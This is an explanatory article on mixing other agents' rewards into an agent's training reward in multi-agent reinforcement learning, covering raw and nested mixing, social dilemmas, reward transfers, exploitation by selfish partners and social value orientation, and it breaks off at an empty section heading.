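# Mixing Other Agents' Rewards into One's Own in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

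## Raw rewards, shaped rewards and two ways of caring about another agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions can raise or lower the others' rewards. Agents that maximise only their own rewards often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. A common remedy is to add a fraction of the other agents' rewards to the reward each agent trains on. Researchers then call the agent prosocial, or say that it cares about the others. "Cares" here describes how the agent's training reward is calculated and implies nothing about feelings.

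A designer can apply that number either to the reward another agent receives from the environment or to the reward that agent trains on, which may already include a share of other agents' rewards. The two designs look almost alike on paper but can lead to different behaviour.

### Agents, returns and Markov games

At each time step an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

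r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

Here r_0 is the reward at the present step, r_1 is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 at the end of a task is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends after the current step. Their example is a Mars rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 at every move, which gives γ = 0.95. Discounting also keeps the return finite when the task never ends. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

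The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Agent i's reward, r_i, depends on the state and on every agent's action, so other agents can raise or lower it. This reward, which comes directly from the environment, is the agent's raw reward. A Markov game with only one state is a matrix game, and a table of payoffs fully describes the two-player case.

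A single agent in a fixed environment has a best policy. In a game, each agent's best policy depends on the other agents' policies, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, and the one the agents reach may not be good.

### Three social dilemmas

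In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define this precisely for games in which each player either cooperates or defects. A strict social dilemma meets three conditions: switching from defection to cooperation always raises the group's total reward, it always lowers the switching player's own reward, and every player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In a partial dilemma, switching lowers the player's own reward only for some of the other players' choices.

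The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of the strict case. The version used here has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player a higher reward whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives the players a total of 2, although mutual cooperation would give them 6.

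The difficulty in the Stag Hunt is trusting the other player. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) set each player's payoff at 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging, whatever the partner does, and vary g, the payoff for hunting alone.

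| | Hunt | Forage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | g, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, g | 1, 1 |

For any g below 1 this game has two stable equilibria, one where both hunt and one where both forage, and both players prefer the first. Which of them a pair of learners reaches depends on how confident each is in the other. A player who expects the partner to hunt with probability p does better by hunting only if 2p + g(1 − p) is more than 1, that is, if p exceeds (1 − g)/(2 − g). With g = 0 the threshold is one half. With g = −4 it rises to five sixths, and a little doubt is then enough to send a player foraging, which gives the partner reason to doubt in turn. (Willis and colleagues class the Stag Hunt as a partial dilemma. With these particular payoffs it misses their first condition, because a lone hunter lowers the group's total from 2 to 1 + g.)

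Cleanup is a Markov game in which a dilemma plays out over space and time. It takes place on a grid of 18 by 25 cells, usually with five players, who earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Waste builds up in a nearby river. In *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), the rate at which apples appear falls linearly with the amount of waste, reaching zero at a saturation point. Each episode lasts 1000 steps and begins with an empty orchard and the waste just past that point, so no apples appear until a player cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing and works only at close range, so players must leave the orchard to do it. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) points out that every agent has an incentive only to pick apples, but if they all do this, no apples grow. Players can also fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1.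 Details vary between versions. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where a language model writes the players' policies, a hit also takes the target out of play for 25 steps.

Ordinary selfish learners do badly at Cleanup. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) trained populations of 30 selfish agents, which learned to stop punishing one another but never learned to keep the river clean. Their collective return ended slightly below zero on average. To get competent players for another purpose, *Should I tear down this wall?* gave some agents a built-in motive to clean, and the groups then collected close to the maximum number of apples. The obstacle seems to be the incentives more than the difficulty of the task.

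### Reward shaping and social terms

Giving an agent such a motive is a form of reward shaping, in which the designer trains the agent on r + F instead of r, where F is an additional term. The sum is called the shaped reward and written u. McKee and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from social psychology, where the "given matrix" contains the payoffs set by the rules of a game and the "effective matrix" contains the values a player places on the same outcomes.

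Shaping began as a way of giving hints. A soccer-playing agent rewarded only when someone scores learns slowly, so the designer may add small rewards for apparent progress. These extra rewards can backfire, as in Murphy's example of a player that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to a next state s′ adds

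F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, these terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1), and so on. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s_0) remains. No action can change it, so the ranking of policies does not change. An agent gains nothing by moving back and forth between two states. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy rank highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

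*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends both halves of the result to Markov games. If every agent's extra term comes from a potential, the Nash equilibria are exactly those of the original game. For any other kind of term, there may be games in which the equilibria change. *ARMS* (2026) establishes the same guarantee of unchanged equilibria for deterministic environments, provided the shaped reward ranks an agent's possible trajectories in the same order as the raw reward.

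In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a social term is meant to remove the equilibrium of mutual defection, so a shaping term that preserved it would be useless. Suppose the row player's training reward is its own payoff plus the whole of its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting yields 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting yields 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating is now the better reply to either action, whereas defecting was before. In the Stag Hunt, the good outcome is already an equilibrium, and the social term is meant to make learners more likely to reach it.

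Willis and colleagues object that this kind of shaping often leaves the source of the additional reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt it. They prefer reward transfer, in which agents commit to giving others shares of the reward they actually receive, so the total stays fixed. The objection has force where the agents belong to different owners, but much less where one designer trains the whole group and can set the rewards. Shaped rewards can also overstate what a group has earned. If two cooperators each count the other's payoff in full, their shaped rewards are 6 apiece, although the environment has paid out only 3 apiece. Comparisons between groups with different social terms therefore have to use raw rewards.

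### Raw mixing and nested mixing

The simpler design adds up what the other agents receive from the environment. In raw mixing, agent i trains on

u_i = r_i + Σ_j w_ij r_j,

where the sum runs over all the other agents. The additive weight w_ij is the value to agent i of one unit of agent j's raw reward, when a unit of its own raw reward counts as 1. A weight of 0 is indifference and a negative weight is spite. The weights together form the weight matrix W, with w_ij in row i and column j, and with zeros on the diagonal because an agent's own reward is already in the formula. In matrix notation, u = r + Wr. Nothing requires W to be symmetric, since A may care about B without B caring about A. Nor do its rows have to sum to any particular figure, whereas each row of the matrix that Willis and colleagues use for reward transfer lists how a player divides up its own reward and must sum to 1.

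Because a return is a sum of rewards, mixing the agents' rewards at every step is equivalent to mixing their returns if they all use the same discount factor.

Many papers write raw mixing with shares instead of additive weights. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent in a two-player game by

u_i = (1 − α) r_i + α r_j,

and call α the agent's level of prosociality. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 0.5 it counts both players equally, and at α = 1 it ignores its own reward. Dividing the right-hand side by 1 − α gives r_i + [α/(1 − α)] r_j. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best, so the two forms describe the same preferences whenever

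w = α/(1 − α), or equivalently α = w/(1 + w).

A prosociality of 0.25 is equivalent to an additive weight of one third, 0.5 to a weight of 1, and 0.75 to a weight of 3. The relationship is far from linear, and α = 1 has no finite equivalent. If an agent in a group of n splits the share α equally among the others, each of their rewards gets an additive weight of α/((1 − α)(n − 1)).

Nested mixing changes one letter:

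u_i = r_i + Σ_j w_ij u_j, or in matrix notation u = r + Wu.

Under nested mixing, agent i adds a fraction of agent j's shaped reward to its own, so if j cares about a third agent, i also gives some weight to that agent's reward. The conversion from α to w no longer works unchanged, because it divides each agent's shaped reward by a constant. Dividing by a constant is harmless when no other agent uses that reward, but here other agents include it in their own, so rescaling it changes how much it counts for them.

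The difference appears when three agents form a chain in which A cares about B with weight 0.5, B cares about C with weight 0.5, and C cares about no other agent.

| W | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that C picks an apple, so that r_C = 1, while A and B receive nothing. Under raw mixing u_C = 1, u_B = 0.5 and u_A = 0: agent A looks only at B's raw reward, which is zero. Under nested mixing u_C and u_B are the same as before, but A now adds half of u_B and ends up with 0.25. Written out in full, A's shaped reward is

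u_A = r_A + 0.5 r_B + 0.25 r_C.

The weight of 0.25 on C is the product of the two weights along the chain and does not appear in the matrix. It is A's effective weight on C, meaning the weight on C's raw reward after all the nesting is worked out. This weight can change what A does. If A could give up one apple so that C gets six, with no effect on B's raw reward, the trade would be a loss of 1 for A under raw mixing but a gain of 6 × 0.25 − 1 = 0.5 under nested mixing.

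A designer could also get this behaviour from raw mixing by writing 0.25 into the empty cell where A's row meets C's column. The two set-ups would behave differently if B's weight on C changed. Under nested mixing, if B's weight on C dropped to zero, A's would too, and if it became −0.5, C's gains would reduce the reward A trains on. Under raw mixing, A's weight on C would stay at 0.25. Nested mixing also needs more information, because the environment provides B's raw reward but not the reward B trains on.

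The arithmetic was easy because C's shaped reward doesn't depend on any other agent's, so the calculation could start there and work back to A. If C also cared about A, each of the three shaped rewards would depend on the other two, and whether they had one finite solution would depend on the size of the weights.

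## Adding others' raw rewards to one's own

Mixing raw rewards avoids that circularity. The environment determines every raw reward before any agent adds others' rewards to its own, so each shaped reward is an ordinary weighted sum and stays finite for any choice of weights. The designer still has to choose the weights, and their best size depends a good deal on the game.

### Shares, sums and means

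In a two-player game, a single number, either a prosociality or an additive weight, fully describes how much weight an agent gives the other's reward. With more players, the designer must also choose whether α multiplies the average reward of the other agents, the average of the whole group (including the agent itself), or the group's sum. The same α produces quite different additive weights depending on this choice.

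| Agent i trains on (1 − α) r_i plus α times ... | Additive weight on each other agent | Value for n = 5, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the mean of the others' rewards | α/((1 − α)(n − 1)) | 0.25 |
| the mean of the whole group's rewards | α/(n − (n − 1)α) | 0.17 |
| the sum of the whole group's rewards | α | 0.5 |

A reported α therefore means little without the formula. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that the sum has a drawback in large groups. In a group of 101 with α = 0.5, the other 100 agents together count 50 times as much as the agent itself, so it has little reason to pursue its own reward. They use the group mean in their five-player weak-link experiments. At α = 1, the group mean and the group sum differ only by a constant factor, and both put an additive weight of 1 on every other agent.

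All three forms treat the other agents alike. A full weight matrix lets an agent count some agents' rewards more than others'. The designer must then choose n(n − 1) weights, which is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten, and most experiments use a single weight instead.

### The Stag Hunt theorem

The effect of a little prosociality is best understood in the Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer use a general version with four payoffs: h for hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the partner hunts, and m for foraging together, where h > c ≥ m > g. Two agents play the game repeatedly. Each estimates the probability p that its partner will hunt and picks the better action given that estimate. After each round, it raises p if the partner hunted and lowers it otherwise.

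For an agent with prosociality α, hunting is worth

p h + (1 − p)[(1 − α) g + α c]

and foraging is worth

p[(1 − α) c + α g] + (1 − p) m.

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the lowest belief at which hunting pays:

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Take h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2. The denominator is 4 and the numerator is 3 − 3α, so p* = 0.75(1 − α). A selfish agent (α = 0) has to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt before it hunts too, while a prosocial agent with α = 0.5 has to be only 37.5% sure. The threshold drops for two reasons. Hunting alone is worth −2 to the selfish agent but only −0.5 to the prosocial one, because half of the prosocial agent's training reward comes from its partner, who receives 1. Foraging while the partner hunts is worth 1 to the selfish agent but −0.5 to the prosocial one, because the partner receives −2.

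If both agents start with beliefs above their thresholds, both hunt, each sees the other hunting, and their confidence only grows. If both start below, they end up foraging by the same logic. When one is above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each revises its belief. Suppose the starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The thresholds above then give these chances:

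| Pair | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with α = 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Changing one agent halves the region from which the pair is sure to fail.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in every game of this type, the set of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting (its basin of attraction) grows as either player's prosociality rises. If just one agent's prosociality reaches a level ᾱ, where 0 < ᾱ ≤ 1, the pair ends up hunting from any starting beliefs strictly between 0 and 1. This level is ᾱ = (m − g)/(c − g), the point where p* reaches zero and the agent hunts whatever it expects its partner to do. The result also holds for symmetric games with more than two actions, provided that the only pure-strategy equilibria have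 both players choosing the same action and that any two actions, taken alone, form a Stag Hunt.

The second half of the theorem is weaker than it looks. In the example c equals m, so ᾱ is 1, and only an agent that disregarded its own reward would hunt whatever its partner did. Hunting alone does the partner no good here, since a forager collects 1 either way. If foraging beside a hunter earned 1.5 instead, ᾱ would be 3/3.5, or about 0.86, still very high. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against values of α near 1 in any case. With α at or below 0.5, an agent gives up raw reward only when the group as a whole gains. With α = 0.75, it would give up 2 of its own reward for its partner to gain 1. Their experiments mostly compare α = 0 with α = 0.5.

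The first half of the result is the part that matters in practice, because it gives a designer a reason to make an agent prosocial even when the designer controls only that agent and cares only about its raw return. If the pair ends up hunting, the agent earns 2 a round instead of 1.

### From matrix games to Atari

The theorem applies to agents that hold explicit beliefs and respond to them perfectly, and reinforcement learners do neither. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more probable when it has led to more reward than usual. Selfish pairs did badly once the penalty for hunting alone was large enough. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt together.

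With five agents, the outcome depended on how they were connected. Each agent chose one action per round, played it against all its neighbours, and received the average payoff. In a star network, where four agents are linked only to a fifth in the centre, a prosocial centre greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence. This is because an outer agent in the star meets only the centre, so it earns 2 by hunting once the centre hunts. In the full network, an agent that hunts when only one of its four neighbours does earns (2 + 3g)/4. When g = −2, this is −1, which is less than the 1 it would earn by foraging.

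Prosociality was little help in one multiplayer game, the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Groups seldom coordinated on full effort, even when all five players were prosocial and A was high. If everyone is at effort 3 and one player moves up to 4, the lowest effort is still 3. That player loses 1 and nobody gains, so no finite weight on the others' rewards can make the move worthwhile. As long as A is above 1, every level of equal effort remains an equilibrium.

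The next experiments used games on a 5 by 5 grid, in which agents had to learn long sequences of moves. In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point, the stag is worth 5 points to each agent if both step on it together, and an agent that steps on it alone loses g points. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents, so agents must decide whether to wait for a plant to mature. Training ran for 200,000 episodes in each game.

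A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what the agents happen to experience while they are still moving at random. In Harvest, they often pick a mature plant by accident, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, which usually meets it alone and learns to keep away, even if it is prosocial. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also had a reason to keep the other from being gored. When the stag ran away from the agents instead, they never learned to hunt it. Prosociality makes a joint catch more rewarding, but the agents stepped on the stag at the same moment too rarely to learn from that reward.

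Escalation gave the smoothest results. Two agents earn 1 point each for every step they take together along a path of lit squares, and if one steps off, the other loses points in proportion to the length of the streak. A modified version of Atari Pong has the same structure. Both players earn a point for each hit, and when one misses the ball, the other loses points in proportion to the length of the rally. Agents learned this version from raw pixels over 380,000 games. In both versions, payoffs changed gradually with prosociality and with the size of the penalty. Agents can always learn to extend the streak slightly, whereas in the other two games they either hunt (or wait) or they don't.

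### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the size of the weight

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mixing has to create the good equilibrium. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with prosociality α trains on the following rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5α |
| **Defect** | 5(1 − α) | 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating is better as soon as α exceeds 0.2. Against a cooperator the agent needs α above 0.4, since only then is 5(1 − α) less than 3. So cooperation becomes dominant at α = 0.4, an additive weight of two thirds. (At exactly 0.4 the agent is indifferent when its partner cooperates.)

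Between the two thresholds, each agent's best reply is the opposite of the other's action. At α = 0.3, defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 1. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one agent cooperates and earns a raw reward of 0 while the other defects and earns 5. The group's total is 5, up from 2 under mutual defection, but all of it goes to the defector.

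The same calculation works for any choice. If an action lowers the agent's own reward by k and raises the others' total reward by b, and the agent gives each of the others the same weight w, the action increases the agent's combined reward when w exceeds k/b. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so the threshold is two thirds.

Willis and colleagues express the threshold as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation is still dominant, which they call the self-interest level, s*. Each player keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, so for two players the formula is the one for prosociality with α = 1 − s. With the payoffs above, s* is 0.6. In their version of the game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, and s* is 0.75.

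The two approaches scale differently with group size. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the others' rewards by 3 in total, split equally among them. The self-interest level is then 3/(n + 2), which falls from 0.75 with two players to 0.6 with three and 0.25 with ten, but the additive weight that a player needs is one third for any n. With ten players, a player that keeps a quarter of its reward gives each of the other nine a twelfth, which is a third of what it keeps. Transfers divide up a fixed amount of reward, so a player must keep a smaller share when it has more partners to motivate. This limit doesn't apply to a designer who writes weights into a training reward.

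Players can give away less of their rewards when each depends on only a few others. Suppose ten players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation brings 3 to a single neighbour. Sharing equally with all the others would require each player to give away three quarters of its rewards, but giving one quarter to the neighbour whose cooperation it benefits from is enough. Willis and colleagues call such an arrangement a minimal reward transfer matrix and find it by linear programming. The program maximises the smallest share that any player keeps, while ensuring that no player gains by defecting, whatever the others do. With n players, this requires n × 2^(n−1) constraints, or 5,120 for ten players. A laptop took 86 seconds to solve a 17-player game, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player.

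### Transfers, gifts and learned incentives

Unlike transfers, raw mixing does not generally conserve the group's total reward. Two players' shaped rewards add up to the raw total only when both have the same α, and in that case mixing and transfer are the same calculation. If A has α = 0.5 and B is selfish, for example, their shaped rewards add up to 0.5 r_A + 1.5 r_B.

A more practical difference is that mixing in a partner's reward changes an agent's own incentives, while giving away part of its own reward changes the partner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a prosocial A with α = 0.5 cooperates and a selfish B defects, so their raw rewards are 0 and 5. If both are selfish but A must give B 30% of whatever it earns, A still defects. B then gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 by cooperating and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 by defecting, so it cooperates. A ends up with 3.5 and B with 1.5, which leaves both better off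 than under mutual defection. Transfers appeal to self-interested agents for this reason, but they require a reward that can be transferred and a way to make the promise binding.

Agents can also decide when to give. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let selfish learners attach a gift of 10, paid out of their own reward, to either action in the Stag Hunt. They prove that gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibrium to a one-shot game, because an agent always does better by keeping the gift. Gifts can therefore matter only during learning. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended with both agents hunting.

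| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone carried a large penalty and did slight harm otherwise, perhaps because the additional actions make exploration harder. Wang and colleagues say gifts helped because early gifts offset the risk of hunting alone. That explanation is incomplete because, in a one-shot game, the partner chooses its gift without seeing what the recipient does. On average, the gift therefore adds as much to the recipient's reward for foraging as for hunting, so the improvement must come from how the learning process handles the additional actions. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs failed to hunt together.

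An ordinary learner has trouble finding out what a gift achieves, since the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore have each agent calculate how its incentives will change the recipient's next learning step, and how the resulting behaviour will affect the giver's own raw reward. They test this in the Escape Room, where, in the smallest version, one of two agents can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Selfish learners never get out, while agents that learn to give incentives consistently reach the best outcome. They also find a near-optimal division of labour in Cleanup. Adding the other agent's raw reward to one's own, at any weight above 0.1, would give an agent reason to pull the lever without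 incentives, but someone would have to set that weight beforehand. The incentives are also not strict transfers, because the recipient adds them to the reward it trains on, but the giver deducts them only when learning what to give, not when learning how to act.

### Exploitation by selfish partners

An agent with a fixed weight on others' rewards keeps that weight however they behave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with α = 0.5 that cooperates with a constant defector gets a raw reward of 0, when it could have had 1 by defecting. But cooperating raises its training reward from 1 to 2.5, so further training won't correct the mistake.

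In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of three kinds of item, with neither knowing what the items were worth to the other. Selfish agents trained on their own reward, and prosocial agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards. When the agents could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, selfish pairs obtained 75% of the highest possible joint reward and prosocial pairs 99%. Prosocial pairs used the symbols to convey information, and a classifier reading their messages could recover one agent's private values with 81% accuracy, against 20% by chance. But most of the prosocial advantage did not depend on communication, since with no channel at all, selfish pairs still obtained 77% and prosocial pairs 95%.

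Cao and colleagues then trained one fixed agent against a community of ten others, either one or five of which were prosocial. A selfish fixed agent took between 76% and 100% of the most it could have won from the prosocial members. When it could tell its partners apart, it took at least 95%.

Language models begin reinforcement learning with a good deal of human cooperativeness already built in, but training each one on its own reward can still lead to greedy play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models this way in three two-player games: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the name and action labels disguised, and two games about splitting items, one of which allowed free conversation. In all three, average rewards settled at the level that greedy play produces. Agents trained this way could also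 exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, run at low reasoning effort, because it was too cooperative.

They also define a version in which every model trains on the sum of all the agents' rewards, which is raw mixing with an additive weight of 1. That removes the conflict between two models trained alike, but it doesn't protect either of them from an outsider. The method they favour, Advantage Alignment, makes the weight depend on experience. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average in that situation. At step t, agent 1 learns from

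A_t¹ + w_t A_t², with w_t = βγ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k¹,

where the superscripts denote the agents and β sets the overall strength. The weight on the partner's advantage is a discounted sum of how well things have recently gone for agent 1. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a single earlier step, an advantage of +2 gives a weight of 1.62, and an advantage of −2 gives −1.62. The agent learns to help a partner after good experiences and to hurt it after bad ones. In the three games, models trained like this reached higher joint payoffs than the greedy ones and still resisted exploitation. Training requires access to the partner's advantages, but the finished model does not.

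Reciprocity of this sort is the main response to the exploitation problem, and Peysakhovich and Lerer also recommend conditional cooperation for social dilemmas. A designer who trains the whole group and admits no outside agents does not need reciprocity, because the group will contain no selfish partners. Fixed weights are riskiest for an agent that will meet outside agents after deployment.

### Noisier learning signals

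Mixing can also slow learning. An agent learns by connecting its actions with changes in its reward, so other agents' rewards add mostly noise if its actions hardly affect them. Suppose the rewards of five agents vary independently and by the same amount, and each agent influences only its own. The variance of a mixed reward is then 1 + 4w² times that of the raw reward, which is twice the raw variance at w = 0.5 and five times at w = 1. An agent at w = 1 would need about five times as much experience to estimate the effect of an action with the same precision. A pure team reward has a related problem, since it also rewards what researchers call lazy agents, which leave the work to the others.

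OpenAI met this difficulty at scale with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, a parameter called team spirit, τ, set how far the heroes shared their rewards:

r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ ρ̄,

where ρ_i is what hero i earned by itself and ρ̄ is the team's mean. (Here r_i is the reward after mixing.) This is the group-mean form from the first table. At τ = 0 each hero trains only on its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same. The additive weight climbs slowly at first, to only one sixth at τ = 0.5, and steeply towards the end. The team's total reward does not change with τ, so team spirit is also a form of reward sharing in Willis and colleagues' sense.

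The heroes had no real conflict of interest, since a team wins or loses together. Individual rewards were meant to make learning easier. A lower team spirit early in training reduced the variance of the updates and gave each hero a clearer signal while it learned to fight.

Another way to limit the noise is to use no more weight than the game requires. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate that weight experimentally in three games, including Cleanup. They first train selfish agents, adding players one at a time, and then gradually lower the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. This is a demanding test, because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits. In one of the seven-player games, the collective reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 at 33%, and 540 at 29%. Giving away more brought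 no further gain. The jump came between additive weights of about 0.33 and 0.4, well below the weight of 1 that a team reward implies. Each figure is based on only five training runs, though the standard deviation at 29% was only 45.

### When more altruists lower welfare

The oddest problem is that altruists can make the group worse off even when they learn perfectly and want only the best for it. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a very large population whose members each cooperate or defect. Some members are selfish, and the rest are altruists who choose whichever action raises the population's average payoff, which amounts to an additive weight of 1. Altruistic perversity occurs when this mixed population can settle at an equilibrium with lower welfare than an entirely selfish population would have.

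Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, S for a lone cooperator and T for a lone defector. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Hill and colleagues prove that perversity requires this curve to be convex, or U-shaped. This means that R + P must exceed S + T, so pairs who choose the same action must on average earn more together than pairs who choose different actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there must also be enough altruists to reach the bottom of the U.

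In their numerical case, R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Selfish players always defect, so each player in a selfish population earns 20. Two cooperators together earn 42 and two defectors 40, but a cooperator and a defector together earn only 23. A few cooperators in a population of defectors therefore lower welfare, and the formula becomes W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20. It reaches its minimum of 16 when about 47% of players cooperate. If fewer players than that are altruists, the altruists defect too, because cooperating would lower welfare. If more are, there is an equilibrium in which about 47% of players cooperate and welfare is 20% lower than if everyone were selfish.

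The bottom of the curve is unstable. The altruists are exactly indifferent there, and a small shift in either direction would send them all towards cooperating or all towards defecting. But the same formula shows that welfare can be just as low in a stable state. If half the population is altruistic and all of that half cooperates, welfare is again about 16, and any altruist who switched to defecting would lower it further. The altruists' cooperation brings welfare above 20 only when they make up more than 94% of the population. Below that, welfare would be higher if they all defected, but no altruist can bring that about alone.

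The payoffs in this example are unusual because a lone cooperator lowers a pair's total from 40 to 23, which violates Willis and colleagues' condition that cooperating must always benefit the group. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, R + P is 4 and S + T is 5, so the curve bends the other way and no number of altruists can leave the population worse off than if everyone were selfish.

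## Social value orientation as an angle between self and others

Social psychologists use an angle, called social value orientation (SVO), to describe how much a person cares about others' outcomes. Different angles correspond to competitive, selfish, cooperative and altruistic people. Researchers in reinforcement learning have turned the angle into two different reward formulas. The first mixes the agent's raw reward with others' raw rewards, using the angle to set the weights. The second penalises an agent whenever rewards are not divided in the proportion it prefers, and it can rank outcomes quite differently from the first.

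### From given payoffs to a ring of orientations

People in experiments often cooperate where game theory predicts they will defect. In 1978, as part of their interdependence theory, Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed that this happens because people act on the effective matrix instead of the given one. The table shows how four preferences transform the row player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

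| Row player, partner | Given payoffs | Competitive (own minus partner's) | Selfish (own) | Prosocial (own plus partner's) | Altruistic (partner's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A competitive player has a stronger reason to defect than a selfish one, while the prosocial and altruistic players do better by cooperating no matter what the partner does.

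These four preferences are points on a ring, drawn on a graph with a person's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' average reward on the vertical axis. An orientation is the direction in which the person would like the outcome to move. Selfishness points to the right, at 0°, and pure altruism points straight up, at 90°. At 45° both rewards count equally, and at −45° the person wants to gain while the others lose. The ring also includes stranger preferences, such as wanting everyone to lose, between −180° and −90°, which *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of traffic congestion, labels sadomasochism. Most work with learning agents stays between 0° and 90°.

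### Two formulas under one name

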